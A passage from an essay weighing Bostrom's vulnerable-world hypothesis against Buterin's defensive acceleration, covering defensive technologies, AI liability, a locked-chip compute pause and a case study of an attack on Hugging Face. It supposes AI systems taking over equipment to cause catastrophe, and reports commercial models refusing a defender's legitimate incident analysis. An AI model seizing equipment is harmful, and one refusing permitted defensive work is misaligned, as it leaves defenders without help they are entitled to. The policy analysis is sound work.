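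A lasting tyranny could itself count as an existential catastrophe. If surveillance has to come before the weapon, people would have to accept the risk of tyranny before anyone could show that the weapon was possible.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, adds that the danger often comes from the central authority. His examples are that research funded by major governments may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic, although this is disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the source of the danger and the organisation best placed to detect it, but it missed several signs.

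These objections give governments a strong reason to look first for protections that require less power over people. But they don't refute Bostrom's hypothesis. If black balls exist and no technical protection is possible, refusing surveillance could mean accepting devastation.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin introduced defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in a 2023 essay on technological optimism and developed it in 2025. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to choose those that spread power rather than concentrate it. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

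He lists four domains of defence. The examples below come from his 2025 essay:

| Domain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Solar panels and batteries, which can keep working when a central grid fails |
| Biological | Air filters, sewage monitoring and vaccines with openly published recipes |
| Cyber | Cryptographic proofs that confirm a fact, such as a valid identity, without revealing anything else |
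| Information | Community Notes, and prediction markets in which people bet on future events |

His biological example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already have filters, pocket testers warn people when the virus is in the air, and 60% of people wear masks when warned and stay home if they test positive. These measures stop the outbreak without a lockdown. The scenario is plausible for a moderately infectious disease. If filters had already cut the number of people each case infects to 1.5, the outbreak would shrink once 60% of people cut their own transmission by 60%.

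Buterin adds decentralisation for two main reasons. Central authorities make mistakes and may abuse their power, so he wants tools that keep people safe even if the wrong people or AI systems are in charge. He also thinks freedom depends on defence being easy. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest side rules, or someone gains power by offering protection and never gives it up. He takes democratic Switzerland as his model rather than a feudal lord in a castle.

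For superintelligent AI, he would start with tools that people direct rather than highly autonomous agents. Brain–computer interfaces and similar technologies would then link people and machines more closely, until the superintelligence combined both. This is much more speculative than filters and patches, and the world may not have enough time for it.

### Liability and a temporary cut in computing

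The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people can't build all these defences in time, so they also have to slow the danger down. His 2023 essay had no specific plan for doing that, but in 2025 he proposed two.

The first is liability. He would hold users responsible first, because they decide what the AI does. Users may be anonymous or unable to pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service. A less familiar idea is to make owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give every owner of a computer network or laboratory a reason to secure it.

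In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the user, the service operator and the developer, so the usual rules would all make the same company liable. Buterin's last rule could have made Hugging Face liable too if the agents had used its servers to cause a catastrophe. Such liability would encourage better security, but it seems harsh on a company whose attackers used flaws that nobody had known about. It would be harsher still on a hospital that can't update its equipment. Buterin accepts that liability wouldn't restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

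If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. He thinks a year of urgent work could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. If the world's AI computing power were tripling every year, a 90% cut would return it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about four years earlier. People could still run trained models on the remaining computing power.

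One way to carry out the cut is to build a lock into new industrial AI chips. The chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so any one body could stop all the chips, but none could keep its own running while switching off a rival's. Consumer devices would be exempt.

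The design limits abuse well, though a government could still gain an advantage by keeping unlocked chips. The design also makes unintended shutdowns more likely. If each body had a one in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of an unintended shutdown in a year would be about 14%. Chips made before the lock existed would keep running, so governments would have to introduce the lock years before they needed it.

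### Do defence and decentralisation go together?

Hugging Face's response to the attack supports Buterin's argument. The company first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attackers' actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

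The case doesn't show that every model should be open. AI companies could have vetted Hugging Face in advance and given it a version of their models that would help. Attackers can also download GLM-5.2. Hugging Face was able to detect and announce the attack without OpenAI's help, which is stronger evidence for decentralisation. If it had relied on OpenAI's monitoring, it would have learned of the intrusion about a week later.

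DNA synthesis counts against Buterin's claim. A few large suppliers can screen every order, and inspectors can check the suppliers. If 10,000 laboratories had their own machines, one of the owners could be an attacker. A team that can make 200 inspections a year could visit each of five suppliers 40 times a year, but each of 10,000 laboratories only once every 50 years. Bostrom therefore prefers a few closely monitored suppliers.

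This conflicts with part of Buterin's own pandemic scenario, in which any modern medical facility can make a new vaccine from published instructions. If this requires making genetic material on site, some of the equipment might also help an attacker. Manufacturers could build screening into every machine, but somebody would still have to decide which sequences to block, and might have to hide parts of the list from attackers.

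Defence is compatible with decentralisation when everyone can safely own the protection, as with filters and software patches, but the two conflict when protection means controlling access to something dangerous. Even then, the regulator controlling access doesn't need unlimited power. A regulator that sees orders for synthetic DNA learns much less about people than one that watches their homes, and courts and outside auditors can check whether it refuses orders for political reasons.
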